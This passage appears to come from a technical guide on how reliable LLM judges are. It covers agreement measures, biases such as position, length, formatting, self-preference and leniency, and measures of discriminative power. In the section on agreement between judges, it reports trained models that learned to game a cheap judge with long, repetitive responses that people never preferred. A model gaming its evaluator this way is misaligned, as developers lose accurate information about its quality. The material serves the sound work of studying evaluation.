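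2. For each response, see whether the judge or the person left out comes closer to that standard. A tie counts as a success for both.
3. Test whether the judge's success rate is significantly higher than the person's success rate minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The allowance reflects the time and money a judge saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

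Suppose that, over 100 responses, the judge comes closer to the standard 10 times, the person comes closer 16 times, and they tie 74 times. Ties count as successes for both, so the judge's success rate is 84% and the person's is 90%. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge has to beat 80%, and 100 responses are too few to rule out chance as the reason it scored 84%. With an allowance of 0.2, it has to beat 70%, which it does comfortably.

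The test is more informative than an agreement figure alone because it compares the judge with individual people on the same responses. But its result depends heavily on the allowance, and the suggested values make experts easier to replace than crowdworkers. This makes sense on grounds of cost, but less so for a developer who hired experts because mistakes would be serious. The test also still uses human ratings as its standard, so it cannot detect an error that most of the raters share.

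### Agreement with another judge

Human ratings are expensive, so some developers compare their judge with a second model instead. *UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) does this for assistants that answer questions using long records of earlier conversations. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each scored the same 1,717 answers from 1 to 10, using the relevant conversations and a reference answer.

The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.85, but they were identical for only 43% of the answers and within one point of each other for 83%. GPT-5.4 was also stricter, scoring 0.39 points lower on average. Correlation ignores a constant difference like this, so a judge that always scores one point lower than another still has a correlation of 1 with it.

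Such a difference matters when a developer uses a cut-off. Qing and colleagues count an answer as degraded if it scores 6 or less, so switching judges could change an assistant's failure rate even if the assistant stayed the same. They average the two judges' scores, which makes the result less dependent on either one, but both judges come from OpenAI and may miss the same problems. The human check was also small. Two graduate students inspected 50 examples during development, partly to see whether the judge had followed its rubric, and passed at least 45 of them.

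Gandhi and colleagues found that judges can also disagree with each other. Claude Opus 4.5 was too expensive to use for training, so they looked for a cheaper judge. On 100 samples, scores from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, had correlations above 0.5 with Opus's scores for the two criteria they had kept, and they trained their models on the small model's scores.

The scores rose steadily during training. But when people compared the trained models' responses with real human ones, they never preferred the models' responses. Before training, the original model had won 36.5% of these comparisons. The models had learned to write long, repetitive responses that the small judge scored highly. This worked less well on Opus. The two judges' moderate agreement on ordinary responses poorly predicted their agreement on responses from models trained to score well with one of them.

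The majority vote of a panel of judges is still often wrong. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested panels of 5 to 17 judges on five collections of test items and found that the vote was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. The error rate was 34% on Chatbot Arena, where the standard is human preference, and some of that may reflect personal taste. But it was also 23% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers.

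Errors also occurred when at least 80% of the judges agreed. In one comparison from Chatbot Arena, every judge chose the first answer, but the human label was for the second. Judges trained on similar text may make the same mistake, in which case their agreement makes a wrong verdict look reliable.

Ba and colleagues therefore estimate the risk of error for each verdict. Their score draws on three signals:

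- how evenly the panel as a whole is divided between the two answers, allowing for each judge's usual tendencies (u);
- how uncertain the individual judges are, and how far their confidence departs from what the rest of the panel would predict (c);
- how much the judges' preferences change when the answers swap places or the rubric changes (s).

They express each signal as a percentile between 0 and 1, relative to other items, and combine them as

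risk = 1 − ∛((1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)).

For one item, on which three of the five judges chose the wrong answer, the signals were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives a risk of 0.79. If a developer accepts only the half of the items with the lowest risk, the error rate falls from 34% to about 20% on Chatbot Arena and from 23% to about 6% on MMLU. Calculating the risk requires no human labels, so the method can help developers decide which verdicts people should check. It cannot certify that the rest are correct, since about 20% of the lower-risk verdicts on Chatbot Arena were still wrong.

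### Agreement with itself

A judge's agreement with its own earlier scores is the easiest to measure, because it only requires running the judge again on the same responses. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts. It compared individual ratings with the most common of ten ratings for the same response, and found that scores changed with the random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices.

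A judge's measured repeatability depends on how the study calculates it. Suppose a judge gives Mara's dull response a 5 on 80% of calls and a 6 on the other 20%. A single score matches the most common score 80% of the time. The scores from two separate calls match each other only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and the second figure is closer to what a developer will see when repeating an evaluation.

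A judge may also be highly repeatable only because it gives nearly every response the same score. The same study found that scores bunched near the top of the scale. Gemini gave the role-play responses top scores for being understandable, and it would presumably have done so again if asked to rescore them.

Repeated calls with one prompt measure only the randomness of the model's output. To find out whether the scores also depend on how the instructions are worded, a developer has to reword the prompt and score the same responses again.

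### A reliability statistic that cannot isolate the judge

Some evaluators try to avoid repeated calls by borrowing statistics from educational testing, which estimate reliability from a single set of results. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined one called KR-20. It applies when a judge answers several yes-or-no questions about each response, and it measures whether responses that do well on one question tend to do well on the others. With K questions,

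KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²),

where pⱼ is the share of responses that get a "yes" on question j, and s² is the variance of the responses' total scores.

KR-20 depends on the responses as well as the judge, so it can be low even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose such a judge answers two yes-or-no questions about each of four responses. If two responses get "yes" on both questions and the other two get "no" on both, s² is 1 and KR-20 is 2 × (1 − 0.5/1) = 1. If instead one response gets "yes" on both, one gets "no" on both, one gets "yes" on only the first question and one gets "yes" on only the second, s² is 0.5 and KR-20 is 2 × (1 − 0.5/0.5) = 0.

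Zhu tested this on 210 short answers to science questions. Each answer came with a checklist of ten claims, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had to identify which ones the answer contained. Zhu had built the answers from these claims, so the correct verdicts were known. For the 180 answers with readable output, the judge was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. An error-free judge would therefore also have scored 0.52, so that figure doesn't measure the judge's reliability.

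The near-perfect match is partly a coincidence. Errors scattered independently at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered in particular questions and answers, which raised it again. But simulations confirmed the general point. With the error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu moved the average KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how widely the answers varied in quality. KR-20 reflects the judge, the checklist and the answers together, and their effects can't be separated from the statistic alone.

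Two other borrowed statistics had a similar problem. The table shows the results when an answer needed at least five of the ten claims to pass.

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 (does not use the pass mark) | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that were correct | 0.928 | 1 |

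The dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy were both higher for the fallible judge than for the error-free one. Both measures treat the ten claims as a sample from a larger set and count chance variation in which claims were drawn as error. That is reasonable for an exam board, but a developer cannot use either measure to find out how often the judge is right.

Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on correct verdicts, where they exist, and reporting the judge's two kinds of error separately. The judge accepted 10.4% of the claims missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Almost all its mistakes favoured the answers, so it would pass more of them than it should.

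## Systematic biases in judge scores

Zhu's judge accepted claims that were missing, and scoring more answers would not have fixed this. This kind of error is a bias, a shift in scores caused by something other than quality. Suppose a judge's scores for Mara's responses vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 and are also half a point too high on average. Averaging 100 scores reduces the random error to about 0.1, but the result is still biased upward by half a point.

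When a judge scores two systems, adding half a point to every response doesn't change their order, but adding it only to long responses gives the wordier system an unfair advantage.

| Bias | Pointwise scores | Pairwise comparisons | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Only if the judge sees several responses together | Affected | Swap the order |
| Length | Affected | Affected | Add words but no information |
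| Formatting and style | Probably affected | Affected | Change the layout but not the content |
| Self-preference | Affected | Affected | Compare the judge's own text with equally good text from another model |
| Leniency | Affected | Mostly cancels out | Score responses with known faults |

### Position

A judge with position bias favours a response because of where it appears in the prompt. The cause is uncertain. The model processes the first response before the second, which may affect the comparison, and its training data may also favour one position. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found strong position bias in every judge they tested, usually towards the first response.

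The standard test for position bias is to show the judge each pair of responses in both orders. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) did this in *Reliability without Validity*, an audit of 21 judges from nine providers with about 541,000 judgments in total. They measured how far the first response's share of wins was from one half on MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with expert votes. This gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model. Among newer models, it was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4.

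Some researchers instead report the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when the order of the responses is reversed. This measure combines position bias with random error. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B had similar flip rates on MT-Bench (18.1% and 18.9%), but MiniMax's position bias was only 0.020, so its flips must have gone in both directions. Flips were more common on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. The median rate there was 17%, compared with 9% on MT-Bench, although Opus 4.6 flipped only 2.2% of its verdicts.

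*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five models, but it tested them on pairs of identical responses. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a position bias of 0.125 in the audit. A tie is the obvious verdict for identical responses, so these pairs may not show how a judge behaves when two responses are different but close in quality.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair of responses in both orders, keep the verdict if the two agree, and record a tie if they don't. In Soumik's tests, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%, but the gains for the other four models were too small to distinguish from chance. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, it lowered all five models' accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. A tie is always wrong on LLMBar, so every disagreement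 between the two orders counted as an error.

A developer who only wants to compare two systems can instead randomize the order of the responses. Each system then appears first about half the time, so the bias largely cancels out of the average without extra judge calls, although individual verdicts can still be wrong.

Ordinary pointwise scoring avoids position bias because the judge sees only one response at a time, but scoring several responses in one prompt brings it back. In Fronset's *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026), a vendor's report on its own benchmark, the first response shown averaged 7.87 out of 10 and the last averaged 7.73.

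### Length

Longer answers are often more thorough, so a judge trained on people's preferences may have learned to treat length as a sign of quality. Early studies found that length had a large effect on verdicts. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating each answer's list in different words. All their judges were vulnerable, although GPT-4 was much less so than the others. Norman and colleagues cite earlier estimates that attributed 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts to features such as length.

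Their own audit seems to contradict this. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was under 0.011 for each of the 21 judges.

Better models cannot be the whole explanation, because Soumik tested five of the same models and found large effects in three. Soumik's test used 50 pairs, each with a response and a padded version about 2.8 times as long that added no facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer response minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

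| Judge | Correlation with length in the audit | Preference for padding in Soumik's test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The pairs in the audit differ in accuracy, relevance and much else, which can outweigh length, whereas Soumik's pairs differ in little except length, so even a mild length preference can decide the verdict. But the judges did not decide on length alone. When the longer response was a complete answer and the shorter one had lost about 60% of its text, all five models chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the padding, so the two Gemini judges may have been responding partly to a familiar style.

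A bias in a judge can have little effect on overall results. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge speech, found that every model significantly favoured the longer response in pairs that people had rated as ties. But only about 20% of the pairs were ties, and the bias did not favour particular systems, so the models' rankings of systems still correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking.

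Chen and colleagues discuss the audit alongside a data set in which response length alone predicts the labels better than an LLM judge does. They argue that both findings can be true because the second is about the labels. If the procedure that produced the good responses also made them longer, length predicts the label regardless of how the judge scores the responses.

The audit's correlations are also suspiciously small. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs, so even a judge that ignored length would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 by chance. Chen and colleagues also matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes using only surface features, so a judge that agrees with those votes should probably show some correlation with length. An error in combining the two presentation orders could explain the small correlations. If the calculation reversed the verdicts but not the length differences, a preference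 for length would cancel out.

Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that length bias is solved, since they used one pairwise rubric and turned off or limited the models' reasoning. Their result is weak evidence about a judge with a different prompt, and even weaker evidence about pointwise scores. In Gandhi and colleagues' training run, models learned to earn high scores with long, repetitive responses, which shows that length can affect pointwise scores too.

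Stronger judges seem to be less biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless padding to responses and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for recent MiniMax models.

Many developers tell the judge to ignore length, as the prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) does, but little evidence shows that this is enough. None of the prompting and voting strategies that Soumik compared reduced length bias in every model. Balancing lengths in the test data can also overcorrect. The makers of RewardBench, a set of better and worse responses, tried to control for length by making the better response the same length as the worse one or shorter. According to Chen and colleagues, the shorter response was then the correct choice in 59.7% of pairs.

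### Formatting and style

Soumik found a larger bias towards formatting. The two responses in each pair had the same content, but one was plain prose and the other used markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

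Markdown can make a text easier to read, so some preference for it could be reasonable. To check, Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four most affected judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to establish what readers prefer, but the gap is large. The judges may have learned that tidy formatting usually comes with a good answer.

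Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Also adding a rubric and judging each pair in both orders raised Claude's preference to 0.73, even though that combination gave Claude its best agreement with human votes. Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before judging, which is more direct when the layout carries no meaning.

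Mara doesn't speak in bullet points, so these figures have little bearing on game dialogue. A judge might instead reward her for dramatic wording or elaborate courtesy, but Soumik did not test such features.

Polished style can also raise scores for unrelated qualities, which is called a halo effect. If a judge scores Mara's contradictory response highly for consistency because it is fluent, the consistency score adds little information to the fluency score. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria that a judge was supposed to score separately. One remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate call.

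### Preference for the judge's own text

Self-preference can extend to text from related models, which often share training data and stylistic habits and so may write much as the judge would. According to tianpan.co's *The LLM-as-Judge Ensemble That Agreed Because All Judges Were the Same Family* (2026), the 2025 paper *Preference Leakage* distinguished three relationships that inflate scores: the judge and the writer are the same model, one inherits from the other, or both belong to the same family.

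A judge's bias toward its own answers is difficult to isolate because those answers may be better. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges of text and images, found that models tended to give their own outputs higher average scores. That difference could partly reflect quality, so a stronger test compares the judge's preferences with those of people or unrelated judges on the same responses. When Soumik gave judges 50 pairs of answers by Gemini and Claude, the judges did not consistently prefer answers from their own model family.

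The size of self-preference varies across current models. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less prone to it, and sometimes more. Switching to a more capable judge is therefore not a reliable way to reduce it.

The usual precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the responses, but ChatNPC did not do this. Hiding the writing model's name helps only if the judge responds to the name, because the judge still sees the model's style.

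### Leniency and bunched scores

A lenient judge gives scores that are too high or accepts responses that it should reject. Training models to be agreeable and failing to notice faults may both contribute to leniency. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, 14 models checked feedback on students' code. They correctly identified over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

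A judge that accepts most bad responses can still look accurate. Suppose 90 of 100 responses are good, and the judge accepts 96% of the good ones and 75% of the bad ones. It is right about 89% of the time, while a judge that accepted everything would be right 90% of the time.

A developer who knows these two rates can correct the overall result. If t is the share of good responses that the judge accepts, f is the share of bad ones that it accepts, and q is the share of all responses that it accepts, then the true share of good responses is

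p = (q − f) / (t − f).

Here q is 0.939, and p is (0.939 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.90. But the correction divides by 0.21, so an error of two percentage points in q shifts the estimate of p by more than nine. Estimating t and f also requires human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into its estimates and allows them to differ between parts of the test set. Such corrections improve the overall estimate but don't identify which responses were bad.

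Long lists of rules make judges more lenient. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) describes a chatbot that encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation of a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but not when it checked a large set of rules that included it. The inconsistency grew with the number of rules in every model tested. Prompting for structured reasoning did not reliably reduce it, but clearer rules and further training did. Checking one rule per call avoids the problem but costs more.

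Other judges are too strict. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that only 0.6% of the flags raised by the judges at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, were correct. Even a slightly strict judge can raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If one response in 10,000 is bad, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of the good ones raises about 100 false alarms for each real failure. MagicSchool made its rubrics more lenient, chose a judge model for each task and flagged a response only if it failed every one of several repeated runs. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and the judges still caught every example in a synthetic set of severe failures.

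Constant leniency does not change the order of responses until scores reach the top of the scale. If a judge adds two points to every score, responses that deserve 8 and 10 out of 10 both get 10. Subtracting two points afterwards corrects the lower scores but does not recover the difference between these two responses. For developers who replace one judge with another, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends calibration only when the scale has shifted, new scoring when the order of responses has changed, and withholding scores when the new judge can no longer tell responses apart.

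Pairwise comparison avoids much of the leniency bias, since equal leniency towards both responses cancels out. For pointwise scoring, the usual remedy is to describe each score level clearly.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge can also misgrade a response because it lacks the knowledge to answer the question. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that judges are least accurate on questions they cannot answer themselves, and that a human-written reference answer helps. The error is systematic because calling the judge again does not supply the missing knowledge. A reference written by the same model may repeat its mistake.

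The audit's results fit this finding. On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, the 21 judges' kappas ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511. On JudgeBench, which tests correctness in subjects such as mathematics and coding, they ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so a judge can match people's preferences fairly well and still be poor at judging correctness.

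*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) asked judges whether prompts about unfamiliar concepts were safe, and found that explaining the concept was sometimes enough to supply the knowledge they lacked.

### Auditing a judge for bias

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges. As Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

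1. Score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary.
2. Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
3. Use several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by having at least two different models score the same output.

The second step can expose leniency that raw agreement hides, but the first can miss bias entirely. Norman and colleagues found in their audit that Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench (0.992) and also the largest position bias. They therefore recommend reporting both measures, along with chance-corrected agreement on at least two kinds of test data.

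A panel of models can share a bias too. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly favoured markdown, so a panel of those four would mostly agree on the better-formatted response. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This stops near-duplicate judges from dominating the vote, but it cannot correct a preference the whole panel shares. A developer can find such a preference by changing the length or layout of a response while keeping its content fixed, and checking whether the score changes.

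## What discriminative power means and how to measure it

Discriminative power is how well a judge's scores separate better responses from worse ones. A judge that gave every response a 4 would have none, so a developer could not use its scores to tell which responses are better. It would still pass most checks for bias, because length, layout and order would never change its scores, and repeated runs would give the same results.

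Discriminative power is always relative to a particular contrast. Suppose a judge gives Mara's apt response an 8, her contradictory response an 8 and her mismatched response a 1. The judge separates apt from mismatched responses, which is the kind of contrast a random-selection control tests, but it doesn't separate apt from contradictory ones.

Leniency is also different from discriminative power. A harsh judge that gives every good response a 3 out of 10 and every poor one a 1 separates them perfectly, and so does a generous judge that gives them 10 and 8. Both can do this without ever giving the same score as a human rater. Conversely, a judge that approves everything can agree with people most of the time without distinguishing good responses from poor ones.

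### Measures for individual responses

Suppose a judge scores four better responses 5, 4, 4 and 3, and four worse ones 4, 2, 1 and 1. The table shows five ways to summarize how well these scores separate the two groups.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | mean of better scores − mean of worse scores | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Standardized difference, d | mean difference / pooled standard deviation | 2 / 1.15 = 1.73 |
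| AUC | (wins + ½ × ties) / all better–worse pairs | 14 / 16 = 0.875 |
| Pairwise accuracy | (wins + ½ × ties) / matched pairs | 0.75 to 1, depending on the matching |
| Poor responses that pass | worse responses at or above the pass mark / all worse responses | 1 / 4 = 25%, with a pass mark of 4 |

The pooled standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the two groups. For m better responses with variance s₁² and n worse responses with variance s₂², it is √(((m − 1)s₁² + (n − 1)s₂²) / (m + n − 2)). Here the variances are 0.67 and 2, which gives 1.15.

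AUC compares every better response with every worse one:

- The 5 beats all four worse scores, for 4 points.
- Each 4 beats three worse scores and ties with the other, for 3.5 points, or 7 for the two.
- The 3 beats three worse scores and loses to the 4, for 3 points.

The total is 14 points out of a possible 16. AUC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen better response outscores a randomly chosen worse one, with half credit for ties. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores give 0.5 on average. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses the same formula to test whether a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

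AUC is short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of better responses that pass against the share of worse ones that pass, as the pass mark falls. With a pass mark of 5, 25% of the better responses and none of the worse ones pass. At 4 the shares are 75% and 25%, and at 3 they are 100% and 25%. The area under this curve is again 0.875.

Eight responses are too few to rely on. There are 70 ways to divide these eight scores into two groups of four, and four of them give an AUC of at least 0.875, so chance alone would produce a result this good about 6% of the time.

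The mean difference is easy to understand but depends on the scale, so a gap of 2 means more on a five-point scale than on a 100-point one. Dividing it by the standard deviation removes that dependence. AUC uses only the order of the scores, so a judge that always gives better responses 3.1 and worse ones 3.0 has a perfect AUC. A developer who blocks responses below a pass mark needs to know what share of poor responses pass and what share of good ones fail.

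Pairwise accuracy compares responses to the same context, which can change the result considerably. If the worse response that scored 4 shares a context with the better one that scored 5, the judge gets all four pairs right. If it shares a context with the better one that scored 3, the judge gets one pair wrong.

Comparing responses across contexts can also make a useless judge look good. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge can achieve an AUC above 0.5 without reading the answer, just by scoring how difficult the question seems. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 easy questions well but only 20 of 100 hard ones. The judge accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one. It therefore accepts 80% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. For a yes-or-no judge,

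AUC = ½ (1 + t − f),

where t is the share of good responses it accepts and f is the share of bad ones. Here AUC is 0.80. Comparing answers to the same question would reveal the problem, because the judge would tie every time and get 0.5.

The same formula gives an AUC of only 0.605 for the lenient judge described earlier, which accepted 96% of good responses and 75% of bad ones.

AUCs vary widely between tasks. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested how well LLM judges could separate medical chatbot answers that clinicians considered complete from those they considered incomplete. On one of the two datasets, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.65 on the other dataset but only 0.50 on this one, and a model with extra biomedical training did no better. The best judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*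 (2026) had an AUC of 0.92 on 517 coding attempts.

The coding study also shows that discriminative power depends on the judge's input. Giving the judges more context raised their AUCs by 0.13 to 0.30.

### Sensitivity and strictness

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates a judge's ability to tell good from bad from its readiness to reject. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to language models that check recommendations. A hit is the rejection of a flawed response, and a false alarm is the rejection of a sound one. If H and F are the rates of hits and false alarms, the standard formulas are

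d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.98) is about 2. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart the judge places the two groups of responses. The criterion, c, measures strictness, and a more negative value means the judge rejects more readily.

| Judge | Poor responses rejected | Good responses rejected | d′ | c |
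|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Strict | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| Lenient | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 |

With equal numbers of good and poor responses, the balanced judge is right 84% of the time and the strict and lenient judges 74%. The difference comes entirely from where they set the pass mark. If the strict and lenient judges give graded scores, moving the pass mark can raise their accuracy to 84% too, but it can't help a judge with a d′ of 0.

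*Beyond Accuracy* uses this distinction to describe two ways a detailed record of a model's work could mislead a judge. The record might make errors harder to notice, which would lower d′. It might also give the judge more to doubt, so that c becomes more negative and the judge rejects more correct work.

Instructions may affect strictness more than sensitivity. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) varied the system prompts of 13 models. After setting aside the other factor in the analysis, prompt type explained about 29% of the variation in c but only 8% of the variation in d′. For prompt clarity, the shares were 19% and 1%. The evidence is indirect because these models were responding to requests, not judging dialogue, but it suggests that telling a judge to be stricter may lower its scores without helping it find faults. Adjeisah and colleagues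 in effect gave this instruction by making 5 or 6 the typical score.

Some settings affect both strictness and discriminative power. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran three models through 168,000 trials of factual discrimination, expecting that temperature might act like a change in strictness. Raising the temperature shifted the criterion but also increased AUC. Cacioli had anticipated this possibility, because temperature changes a model's answer as well as its confidence in that answer.

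The formulas for d′ and c assume that the judge's impressions of good and poor responses follow normal curves of equal width. When a judge gives graded scores, AUC avoids this assumption.

### Telling systems apart

In information retrieval, the study of search engines, "discriminative power" usually refers to whole systems. Sakai (2007), in *On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, defines it by the number of pairs of systems between which a measure finds a statistically significant difference. Researchers often report this as a share:

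discriminative power = pairs with a significant difference / (k(k − 1) / 2),

where k is the number of systems. Sakai compared 15 systems, which make 105 pairs. For each pair, he drew 1,000 random samples from the original search topics, with replacement, to test whether the difference in scores was larger than chance would explain.

A judge can separate systems reliably while barely separating individual responses. Suppose system A's responses average 0.3 points more than system B's, and each system's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. Then d is 0.2, and if the scores follow normal curves, a response from A outscores one from B only 56% of the time. But with 1,000 independent responses from each system, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, so the gap is more than four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance.

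The share of system pairs that a measure can separate also depends heavily on the systems and the test data. *New Metrics to Encourage Innovation and Diversity in Information Retrieval Approaches* (2023) reports results for a simple measure, the share of relevant documents among the first 100 retrieved. At the 95% significance level, this measure separated 218 of 406 system pairs (54%) in one collection and 61 of 2,016 (3%) in another.

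The share also depends on the statistical test. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (2025) found that one recommended test, a randomized version of Tukey's, produced few false positives but missed many real differences. A low share may therefore result from a cautious test rather than from the measure.

A developer may find it more practical to ask how many responses they need to detect a difference between two systems. *Rank-Deviation Quality* (2026) estimates the equivalent number of queries for search by repeatedly drawing samples of 25 to 2,000 queries. For each of 66 system pairs, it finds the sample size at which a test detects the difference 80% of the time. A developer could do the same with a judge's scores for two versions of Mara.

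Finer judgments can reveal differences that a coarse scale hides. *Assessing top-k preferences* (Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, 2020) describes a question about foods high in iron for which 55 passages had received the top grade, although some were clearly more complete than others. A measure based on people's direct comparisons of the best passages showed significant improvements between modern search systems that a standard measure would have missed.

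However, a measure can separate systems well without measuring quality. A word counter would separate a talkative version of Mara from a terse one with very high statistical significance, regardless of which gave better answers. *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (2021) treats discriminative power as a form of reliability, partly because calculating it requires no human ratings. The study separately checks how often a measure agrees with users' preferences between two responses, to find out whether it picks the better one. The two uses of "discriminative power" are easy to confuse, but AUC, unlike the share of system pairs, needs labels that show which responses are better.

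### The discrimination parameter in item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, models the probability that a student of a given ability answers a question correctly. Each question has a difficulty parameter and a discrimination parameter, the latter describing how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to judges, treating the response as the student and the judge's prompt as the question.

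Their model assumes that the judge forms an impression of each response, equal to its underlying quality θ plus random noise. The judge gives a score of at least k if the impression reaches a threshold βₖ. With noise of a standard bell-like shape (the logistic distribution), the probability of this is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ))).

The discrimination parameter α is large when the judge's scoring has little noise. Suppose the threshold for a score of 4 is 0, and two responses have qualities of 1 and −1. With α = 3, their probabilities of scoring at least 4 are 95% and 5%. With α = 0.5, the probabilities are 62% and 38%, so the judge will often rank them wrongly. Raising all the thresholds makes the judge stricter but leaves α unchanged, much as the criterion c can change without affecting the sensitivity d′ in signal detection.

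Choi and colleagues tested seven judges, using four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. They estimated a separate α and set of thresholds for each version but a single θ for each response. They did not compare α between judges, because a judge that uses only the scores 3 to 5 has fewer thresholds than one that uses the whole scale. Instead, they calculated four other measures:

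- **Prompt consistency** compares how tightly θ clusters within each score under the four prompt versions. The team accepts a variation of up to 10%.
- **Marginal reliability** is the variance of the θ estimates divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. The team accepts values above 0.7.
- **Discrimination breadth** is the gap in median θ between the responses with the highest and lowest scores, divided by the same gap for human raters.
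- **Distributional distance** measures how far the judge's distribution of θ is from the human one.

On Topical-Chat, a dataset of dialogue responses, marginal reliability was mostly between 0.7 and 0.87 for naturalness, coherence and engagingness, but only 0.34 to 0.53 for understandability. Choi and colleagues interpret low values as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. But as Zhu points out, the statistic also depends on how much the responses vary. If nearly all of them are understandable, even a very good judge can get a low value.

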